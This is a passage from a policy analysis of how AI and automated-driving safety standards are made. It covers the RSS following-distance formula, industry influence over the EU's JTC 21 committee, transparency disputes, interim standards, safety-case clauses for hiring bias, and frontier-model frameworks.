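The other public route starts from mathematics. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver assistance technology that Intel bought that year, published *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" into formulas that a car's software can check. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

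*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

where *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes *ρ* seconds to respond and might accelerate at up to *a* in that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than *B*. The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the distance in which the front car might stop.

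How much safety the formula provides depends on the assumptions. If both cars travel at 100 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 69 metres. If the developer instead assumes that the front car will never brake harder than 6 m/s², the distance falls to about 53 metres. Traffic flows better and fewer drivers cut in, but the cars collide if the front car does brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car performs no better than assumed.

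In late 2019, IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards, approved a project called "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making". Jack Weast of Intel chaired the working group, and Intel offered RSS as a starting point. Companies and other organisations voted, rather than individuals.

The group published IEEE 2846 in 2022 under a more modest title, "Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems". The standard sets out which assumptions about other road users a developer's model has to make in common situations. For a car following another, these include how hard the car in front might brake. The standard does not fix the values of these assumptions or prescribe RSS or any other model.

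Mobileye therefore did not get its formula made compulsory, although it chaired the group through its parent company. It still did fairly well, since RSS already makes assumptions of this kind and Mobileye would have had little to change. Competitors using other models could also keep them. The lack of set values matters most to the public, because two companies can make all the required assumptions and still leave different gaps, 69 metres in one case and 53 in the other.

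Companies may like being free to choose their own values, but there is also a technical reason to let them, because sensible values depend on the road, the weather and how people drive locally. The same two reasons could explain why the committees were reluctant to set numbers in ISO 21448 and UL 4600. But the European Commission set an indicative limit on deaths, which suggests that the committees' reluctance was not purely technical.

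Companies also wanted different things. Intel's 2019 criticisms of SOTIF and UL 4600 have some merit, but Intel was promoting a rival approach at the time. When the chipmaker Nvidia announced its own safety model that year, Mobileye publicly accused it of imitating RSS. Carmakers and suppliers have different interests too, because a carmaker gains from a standard that makes suppliers hand over more evidence.

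### Seats on the car safety committees

UL 4600 went to a panel of about thirty voting members, including developers of automated vehicles, suppliers, insurers, academics and public authorities. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards organisations, has a rule of thumb that no single category of interest should make up more than a third of the voters on a safety standard. This stops developers from outvoting everyone else, but businesses can still hold a majority because a developer, its supplier and its insurer can fall into different categories.

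Companies other than carmakers can also have a stake in a standard. Koopman was a voting member of the panel, and his company sold safety services to developers of automated vehicles. A standard that requires a safety case creates work for such a company. That is a reason to read his defence of UL 4600 with some care, though it doesn't make the standard worse.

ISO has no comparable limit, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown of its automotive working groups by employer. The published papers suggest a strong industry presence, since many participants and close observers worked for companies such as Bosch, BMW and TÜV SÜD.

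Simon Burton, the convenor of the group that wrote ISO/PAS 8800, had spent years at Bosch but worked for the German research organisation Fraunhofer when the project began, and later moved to the University of York. A headcount by current employer would list him as an academic and miss his time in industry. His published causal model closely resembles the one in ISO/PAS 8800, so not all borrowed text comes from companies.

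### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying in Brussels, tried to count the members of JTC 21. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
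| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. When the group put its figures to the European Commission, officials acknowledged in their *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and defended this as normal for highly technical standards. They also said they had no official figures yet.

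The committee then ran its own survey through its inclusiveness task group, which sent out a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 that included a question about which interests the experts represented. In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. That leaves industry in the minority, the reverse of what officials had written 13 months earlier. The results are on a platform that only participants can use, and the Commission did not give a response rate.

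Both counts could be accurate for the people they covered. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added names from posts and conference profiles. It could not confirm every membership, and it acknowledged that some members don't advertise theirs. This method could well find some kinds of members more often than others, because a consultant can win clients by mentioning a seat on the committee, while a civil servant gains little from doing so. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias.

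The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 people in the sample, the sample missed 57. Companies and consultancies would make up 39% of the committee if none of those 57 worked for them, and 68% if all of them did, so the sample alone can't show whether they hold a majority. A questionnaire has a similar weakness, because the experts who care most about inclusiveness may be the most likely to answer it.

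How consultants are classified may matter even more. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies, but a self-employed consultant might well tick "independent" on a questionnaire. Moving all 24 consultants out of the business column would cut its share from 55% to 38%, so the classification can determine whether business has a majority. This is an extreme case, since some of the consultants worked for Deloitte and Ernst & Young and are unlikely to call themselves independent.

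It is hard to check which category a consultant belongs in. At meetings, participants hear a person's name and country. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies pay them to speak in countries where the company has no office. The committee's platform shows which national standards body appointed an expert but not who employs that expert. Officials therefore could not have used the membership list to verify either of their statements about the majority.

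### From headcount to influence

The headcount is weaker evidence about the largest technology companies than about business in general. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) reported the 55% directly after the charge that big tech companies are disproportionately involved, so a reader could easily mistake it for big tech's share. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, together about 8% of the sample. More than half of the company representatives worked for European businesses, including the testing company DEKRA, which may profit from stricter tests.

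A multinational, such as a big technology company, can join the national standards body of each country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries support the same view in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Another participant, formerly with the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment by another country's expert who worked for the same company. Since a working group looks for general agreement, a few people from one company can make an opinion appear more widely shared than it is.

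National bodies also cast the votes on a draft. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members of the national AI committee came from industry. In Britain, industry had more than half of the 89 seats and civil society had two. An official on one national committee said about twenty people really followed the work and at most five wrote the standards, so the membership lists may understate the influence of anyone who can pay an employee to attend.

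Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed on, which limits their influence, but someone with the time to lead a delegation also has more chances to shape that position. Microsoft hosted a meeting of JTC 21 in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin was at a university in Bath.

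Smaller organisations often struggle to take part in standardisation at national level. In the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents.

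### Posts and money for the other side

EU law recognises four organisations as representatives of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They can take part in discussions and receive EU money, but they can't vote on the standards. The amounts below are annual averages for all their work on standards, not just AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU funding per year |
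|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | Leads Working Group 2 | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | Chairs the inclusiveness task group | €366,000 |

A small-business organisation led Working Group 2, which is responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The group wrote EN 18286, the only standard the Commission has cited so far. ANEC's experts contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). These facts count against the claim that large companies simply write the standards.

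The money is less impressive, at about €4.2 million a year for four organisations that have to cover subjects from toys to machinery as well as AI. The European Commission says the funding offsets most of their costs of taking part, but concedes that they still have trouble with long procedures, the cost of participating and a shortage of people who know how standardisation works. An ETUC representative described consolidating everyone's feedback while attending the meetings as a full-time job, and a large company can assign several people to it.

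SBS also represents businesses. A small company that sells hiring software may, unlike a multinational, want rules that are clear and cheap to follow, but it has no more reason than a multinational to want a strict limit on bias.

### Whose text did JTC 21 start from?

At JTC 21, companies supplied text mainly through international standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the committee's projects closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. Six of the seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor had an editor from a company, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. A Huawei vice-president chaired the ISO/IEC AI committee.

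Companies can also submit their internal policies as material for a standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in the standardisation work, explained that drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, and that the closer the standard stays to a company's policy, the less the company has to change. This is plausible, but he did not name a clause that had come from a company in this way. Because the working drafts are confidential, outsiders can't make the kind of comparison that is possible for the two car documents. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), one of the better public sources on the committee, refers readers to their national standards bodies for details.

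The best-documented dispute is over ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item. An expert active in both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to make it the quality management standard for the AI Act. The expert said that its concept of risk would have let companies balance profit against human rights.

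However, the push failed, and the committee agreed to go through the international standard line by line, keep what fitted and write the rest itself. The companies also had a legitimate argument, since a business that operates worldwide would rather run one management system than two. Some advocates of ISO/IEC 42001 may not have cared about its definition of risk.

The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay. Providers did benefit, because the late standards helped to postpone the high-risk requirements. But this does not show that companies caused the delay, and the interviewees offered no direct evidence of intent.

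Company influence may do the most harm where a standard has to settle a question of values. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, argue that the AI Act leaves such questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. CEN and CENELEC arguably lack the legitimacy to decide for themselves how much bias is acceptable, and if they instead look for agreement among diverging interests, they may never find it. A committee can avoid the problem by prescribing a procedure and letting each company set the limit, as the draft on risk management does. This suits companies, but nobody has yet shown that they insisted on it.

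### Do the makers of a standard have to work in public?

The legal dispute over JTC 21 stems from an earlier case about a building in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had used crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt, and the floors cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell. The contract dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret it. The Court could do so only if the standard counted as EU law, and in 2016 it ruled that the standard did. Although a private body had written the standard, it had done so at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and the standard had legal effects once the Commission published its reference.

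In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their standards. In March 2024 the Court ruled for the two organisations, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

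Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if harmonised standards are law, the process of writing them should be transparent too. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. In July it complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted these documents published, consultants to declare their clients, and rules on balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups. In August the Commission told it that the department responsible did not hold the documents. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September (Anjinho, 2025).

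In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission argued that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. It said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the 2024 ruling does not cover them, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that the public can comment on each draft during the enquiry stage, and that member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after its reference is published.

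This reading of the ruling is reasonable, but the Court left the question open. The European Ombudsman pointed out in April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not said whether an overriding public interest might also apply to minutes or lists of participants. The lack of legal effect also seems a weak reason for secrecy by itself, since members of the European Parliament debate bills in public before those bills have any legal effect. For EN 18286, cited in October 2026, the Commission's own reasoning now supports access to the finished text, but still not to the minutes.

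The Commission also rejected applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. That is a good argument against excluding companies but not against disclosure, since a Microsoft engineer could contribute just as much with "Microsoft" next to her name on a public list. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce their sales.

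To publish a list of members and their employers, CEN and CENELEC would have to change their code of conduct, which bars participants from revealing who else took part, or who they work for, without consent. The rule protects people who want to speak freely or depart from their employer's position. Most of that protection would remain if the list did not record who said what.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary of her decision in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent,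 and made a series of suggestions.

Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced the outcome under the headline "Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI". The Ombudsman supported Corporate Europe Observatory's general aim but did not find that the Commission had acted wrongly, and an Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. The headline alone could therefore give the impression that the group had won more than it did.

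The Commission had already proposed changes to the whole standardisation system that October. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the changes are meant to speed up the work and give smaller companies more representation. The emergency measures of October 2025 had shown that these aims can conflict, because a small drafting group works faster partly by leaving people out.

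## Which parts of the automotive approach could the EU standards use?

A mistake in a cited JTC 21 standard can create a legal presumption that an unlawful AI system complies with the law. A mistake in ISO/PAS 8800 can make cars less safe, but the document carries no such presumption. This difference limits what JTC 21 can borrow from the automotive committees. Three of their practices look useful at first sight: they published provisional documents, left each project to make its own safety case, and wrote for a single industry.

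### Provisional documents

ISO/PAS 8800 needed only a simple majority of the participating members voting for approval, and it was published almost five years before the first parts of the full standard are likely to appear. A carmaker could write it into a supplier's contract straight away.

A similar document on bias would be less useful to a company that sells hiring software in the EU, because following it would not give the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited standard. The company could tell an authority that it followed the document, as evidence of care, but the authority would be free to disagree.

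The EU already has other ways to cope with late standards.

The Commission can publish guidance on how it interprets a requirement. This is the nearest thing to a PAS, because it is fairly quick to produce and gives no presumption of conformity. A national authority would need a good reason to depart from the guidance, but it does not bind the courts.

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not match the request or do too little for fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable harmonised standard is expected to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. A system that follows the common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that chooses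 another solution must justify that it is at least equivalent, so departing from common specifications requires more justification than departing from a standard.

The missed deadlines seem to meet the first condition for most of the ten areas in the request. But common specifications can be late too. The EU's 2017 medical devices law called for them by May 2020 for products such as coloured contact lenses and dermal fillers. The EU postponed that deadline by a year because of the pandemic, and the Commission then missed the new one by about 18 months.

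The *Joint statement Common Specifications*, hosted by the Spanish standards body UNE, helps explain why. It argues that the necessary expertise sits in CEN, CENELEC and their telecommunications counterpart ETSI, and that matching it would require building a parallel structure. It calls for the Commission to spend the money on preparing its standardisation requests instead. Standards bodies have an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is strong for AI because the Commission would need the same technical experts that JTC 21 has trouble finding.

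Copyright is another obstacle, because the Commission can't simply copy a useful passage from an ISO standard into a common specification. ISO sells its standards, while common specifications are part of the law and free to read. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, calls the copyright question unresolved and says the EU has to settle it for common specifications to be accessible and compatible with international standards.

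Despite these problems, the EU is making more use of common specifications. The Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026) records a provisional agreement from May on their use in a group of product laws, including the Machinery Regulation. However, the Commission has said it has no plans to write any for the AI Act.

The EU instead postponed its requirements for high-risk AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The reasons in its preamble include late standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before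 the first of the old dates.

Postponement protects companies from having to comply without standards, but it prolongs the harm to people affected by AI systems. The hiring software in the earlier example wrongly rejected 500 older applicants a year, so a further 16 months would add about 670 wrongful rejections. Ordinary discrimination law still protects these applicants, but few find out why the software rejected them.

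The new dates may not be late enough either. EN 18286 took a year to go from the working group's agreement to citation. At that pace, any draft its working group has not agreed on by the start of December 2026 will miss the first new date. Companies also need time to apply a standard after citation. The drafts on datasets and bias had not gone to public enquiry by July.

### Interim documents with legal effect

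In October 2026 the Commission proposed something closer to a PAS with legal force. The proposal would replace the 2012 regulation on European standardisation, the legal basis for harmonised standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists the problems behind the proposal, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and poor adaptation to fast-moving technology, particularly software. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* reports that the Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the single market.

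The Commission wants to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. According to EUbusiness, several of its measures bear on JTC 21's difficulties:

- Interim documents could support conformity while the full standard is still in development.
- Standards requested by the Commission would have clearer deadlines, with common specifications as a "targeted fallback".
- Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised technical work.
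- Companies could make more use of outside technical specifications, under defined conditions.

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes the first measure in nearly the same words, as "using interim outputs to support conformity". Much depends on what "support" means. If an interim document gives a full presumption of conformity, the hiring company can rely on it almost as it would on a standard. If the document is only evidence that an authority has to consider, the company is not much better off than it would be with guidance.

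A majority of national bodies can safely publish a half-settled PAS because it gives nobody legal protection. A full presumption would give companies that protection, so experts who disagreed with the document would have a much stronger case for holding it up. An error in a statistical test could also protect discriminatory software for years. The shortcut that CEN and CENELEC adopted in 2025 has the same weakness.

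ISO's six-year limit on a PAS suggests a partial answer. An interim document on bias could expire after, say, two years and give a presumption of conformity only for the clauses the working group had agreed on. Companies could then use the settled parts early, and the committee would have a deadline for the rest. No provisional document can help much with the most contested clauses.

Allowing outside specifications could also reopen the argument over ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21 rejected it as its quality management standard because of how it defines risk, and whether a company could still use such a document depends on the "defined conditions".

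None of this is likely to help before December 2027. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and national governments have only begun to collect views on it. Sweden's government asked for comments on 6 November, in Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026). Even if both institutions agree quickly, someone will then have to write the interim documents.

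### Can a standard require a safety case?

JTC 21 may not be able to follow ISO/PAS 8800 in leaving the details to each project's own argument, because the Commission checks every harmonised standard before citing it. Outside experts called harmonised standards (HAS) consultants help with this check. They use a checklist to assess whether the requirements are clear, whether someone else can reproduce the tests, and whether an assessor can verify compliance objectively.

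How a safety case would fare depends on how the committee writes the clause. For the hiring software, it could write:

> The provider shall document an argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not disadvantage older applicants to an unacceptable degree.

Suppose the provider has decided that a gap of two percentage points is acceptable. It tests the software on 1,000 older applicants and 1,000 equally qualified younger ones. The software rejects 12% of the older group and 10.5% of the younger group, a gap of 1.5 points, and the provider argues that this is within its limit.

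One assessor accepts the argument. Another points out that the gap in a sample can differ from the true gap, and calculates the highest value that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

0.015 + 1.645 × √[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.105 × 0.895) / 1,000] ≈ 0.038

The second assessor rejects the argument because the true gap could be as large as 3.8 points. Both assessors have applied the clause correctly but reached different conclusions, so the clause would fail the checklist.

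The committee could instead write:

> Before testing, the provider shall record the largest acceptable difference in rejection rates between equally qualified applicants over and under 50. It shall test the version it intends to sell, using applicants whose data was not used in training. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference shall not exceed the recorded value. The provider's argument shall cite this result, list the ways the test applicants may differ from real ones, and state what the provider did about each.

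Now both assessors have to fail the provider. With the same rejection rates, it would need about 21,600 applicants in each group to pass. (The standard would also need a procedure for deciding who counts as equally qualified, which may be the hardest part to write.)

So a standard can require a safety case and still meet most of the checklist. An assessor can verify that the argument exists, that it contains what it should, and that the tests support its numbers. But an assessor can only partly verify compliance with the last sentence of the clause, because they can check that the provider has listed some differences between test applicants and real ones, but not that it has thought of the important ones.

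A serious objection is that the parts an assessor can check may not be the parts that make people safer. A provider could record a limit of ten points, pass easily, write a tidy argument and claim the presumption of conformity. UL 4600 has a similar weakness, since its assessor mainly audits whether a safety case is complete and traceable. In the EU the problem is worse for hiring software, because the Act lets the provider do its own conformity assessment. An authority has to approve an automated car before it goes on sale, but nobody outside the company has to read the argument for the hiring software until something goes wrong.

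The committee could fix the limit in the standard, but then engineers would be deciding how much discrimination is tolerable. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* summarises a proposal from consumer representatives to give the Commission a bigger part in such questions. The Commission would keep final responsibility for whether standards respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and a permanent assessment body that draws on several disciplines would replace the HAS consultants. A lawyer in that body might notice that a limit of ten points conflicts with discrimination law, which a statistician could easily miss.

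The current rules allow a more modest solution. The committee already has to separate the clauses needed for legal compliance from the rest, so it could put the measurable tests in those clauses and the open-ended argument in the rest. A provider that passed the tests would get the presumption of conformity, and an authority investigating a complaint could still ask to see the argument. Some providers would write the argument carelessly, or not at all, because doing it well would gain them nothing legally.

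Dropping the argument would still be a mistake. Some employers reject everyone below a certain rank without looking at their applications, and the statistical test can't detect this because it happens outside the software. A provider that has to explain why its system is fair in use has at least one occasion to consider this practice.

### How the AI Act treats cars

When neural networks began to be used in cars, ISO's automotive committee already had an agreed way of analysing hazards and a common measure of harm, which is injury to people. Engineers also knew what ASIL D meant. JTC 21 has no such starting point for hiring, credit or policing, where the harm may be an unfair decision rather than a physical injury.

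The AI Act has little direct effect on the automotive industry, which has the most experience of AI safety standards. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, such as medical devices, the Act's requirements apply together with the product's own law. Section B includes vehicles and aircraft. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that only a few articles apply to high-risk AI in these products, covering classification, testing in real conditions, and changes to other laws.

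A network that detects pedestrians can therefore be high-risk under the Act without being directly subject to its requirements on data, accuracy or human oversight. Instead, the Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components under vehicle law. The European Parliament and Council expect the product laws in Section B to include corresponding requirements "in due course", but give no date.

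A JTC 21 standard on datasets therefore does not directly help a carmaker get a vehicle approved. ISO/PAS 8800 seems a more natural source of technical detail for future vehicle rules, because it already fits the hazard analysis that carmakers use.

### What changed for machinery

Machinery resembles cars more than hiring software does. Machinery engineers have a standard method of risk assessment and grade safety functions from "a" to "e", much as the car industry does with ASILs. As adopted in 2023, the Machinery Regulation also required an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

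The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, put machinery in Section A, so a machine builder faced two sets of requirements for one component. Regulation 2026/1744 amended both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. This brings machinery closer to the arrangement for cars, where the product's own law deals with AI.

The 2026 regulation also clarified what a "safety component" is, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. In a packing robot, for example, AI that stops the arm when somebody reaches in has a safety function, but AI that finds the fastest path for the arm does not, because it only improves performance.

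However, the exemption may be smaller than it looks. The definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people, and a badly planned path could swing the arm into a worker. It is unclear whether that counts as a "failure" if the software did exactly what its designers intended, and the same question led the car industry to write ISO 21448.

Products that stay in Section A may also be exempt from some duties under the Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where companies can skip a duty because the product's own law gives equal or better protection. The European Parliament and Council allow this only if the overall level of protection stays the same.

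### Should each sector have its own AI rules?

The main arguments for moving more sectors out of the Act's direct reach are that the people who write machinery standards already know how robots injure workers, and that manufacturers would avoid duplicate work. If those people also write the AI requirements, they can base the requirement for the camera on the distance the packing robot's arm needs to stop, whereas a cross-sector standard can hardly require more than that the camera be accurate enough. The robot's builder can also do one hazard analysis and keep one technical file.

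But a sector's usual measure of harm can hide problems that the AI Act was meant to catch. Suppose the camera on the packing robot misses a hand once in 10,000 times, which meets the safety target. It misses one in 20,000 for four-fifths of the workers, but about one in 3,300 for the remaining fifth, who have darker skin, so they face six times the risk. A good safety engineer might discover this, but a standard that sets only an overall rate would not require anyone to check. The Act requires providers to examine their data for bias that could affect people's health and safety or lead to discrimination.

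Separate rules could also diverge. A company that sells the same camera software for robots, lifts and tractors might have to meet three different requirements for training data, each written by a committee with few machine learning experts.

The biggest difficulty is that many of the Act's high-risk uses have no counterpart to the automotive committee. Nobody has spent decades writing technical safety standards for hiring software, for example. Still, the United States has had a numerical measure of discrimination in hiring since 1978. Under the "four-fifths rule", a selection rate for one sex, race or ethnic group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally treated as a sign of discrimination. If an employer interviews 60% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants, the ratio is 83%, so the employer passes despite the ten-point gap. A provider that limited the gap to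 two points would reject the same result. A sector can therefore agree on a number before it adopts AI, but that number may reflect a compromise that people in another country would not accept.

The car industry adapted the general functional safety principles of IEC 61508 to its own needs, which suggests a middle way for the EU standards. JTC 21 could write common rules on matters such as labelling data and keeping records, and leave acceptable error rates to sector committees where these exist.

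The 2026 regulation takes a step in this direction. Its preamble says the Commission should ask the standards bodies, without undue delay, for documents that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product laws. A medical device manufacturer could then follow one document instead of two. But these documents are supposed to build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited, and it has cited only one for the AI Act so far, on quality management. A combined standard for the data or accuracy of a medical device therefore has to wait until JTC 21 finishes the general version.

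## Can the approach be extended to frontier AI models?

JTC 21 knows which uses its standards must cover because the AI Act lists those that count as high-risk. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is not limited to a list of uses. One customer may use it to write a cover letter and another to find a security flaw in a bank's software. Lawmakers have responded by regulating the model's developer, and they have mostly let the developer write its own plan for managing the risks.

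### Rules that rely on company documents

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which ETUC summarised as transparency and copyright requirements, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must, for example, give documentation to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

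A company can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies. The code's safety chapter calls for each company to write a safety and security framework, decide in advance which risks it will accept, and send the European Commission a report on each model. This resembles ISO/PAS 8800, where the developer also sets the criteria and argues that it has met them. The Commission has endorsed the code, but following it does not bring the presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards bring.

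Three US states have passed laws along similar lines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to check the companies' claims. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois goes furthest on checking, requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

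SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A formal standard for frontier models would therefore matter in California as soon as it was published, without an equivalent of the EU's citation step. A developer could choose not to follow the standard, but would find it hard to omit it from the framework.

The federal government relies on a voluntary accord and on intervening in particular releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026. It focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord"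 on AI standards*). Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the commitment as a path to self-regulation but noted that it leaves other questions open (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

One of those questions is which criteria auditors will use. The government has its own, but the White House had not released the testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A published standard would at least let developers, auditors and critics read the same criteria.

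### Is anyone writing a formal standard?

The approach can be extended to frontier AI models in the United States. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people to join project INCITS 594202x, a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI, such as advanced cybersecurity and biological threats. INCITS, which runs the project, also represents the United States in the ISO/IEC committee on AI, so the framework could later become an international proposal.

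The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading developers, backs the project. Academics, officials and civil society can also take part, but the developers already have frameworks to offer as a starting point, much as eleven companies had a paper on automated driving ready in 2019. The announcement gives no date for a draft.

Meanwhile, the US standards institute NIST has worked on a "zero draft" about AI testing in general, a text that it prepares and then hands to a standards organisation. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, supported the effort in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025).

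The EU has the legal power to order a standard for frontier models but has not done so. The European Commission's current standardisation request is for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* also provides for requests on general-purpose models, "as applicable". The Commission wants to test the code of practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. Until the Commission requests such a standard, no developer can obtain a presumption of conformity for a model.

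None of the ISO/IEC projects in Portail Qualité's July overview of major projects has frontier models in its title. This is not conclusive, because the overview names only some of the 48 standards the committee had in development. Two projects come fairly close. ISO/IEC opened a ballot in October 2024 on TS 25568, which gives guidance on the risks of generative AI. Singapore proposed a standard on benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The standard is meant to make test results reproducible and comparable, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. The functional safety specification TS 22440 would matter for a frontier model mainly once somebody builds the model into a safety-related product.

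### Steering a car by talking to a language model

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (June 2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover used the automotive standards to assess proposals to let a large language model control a car.

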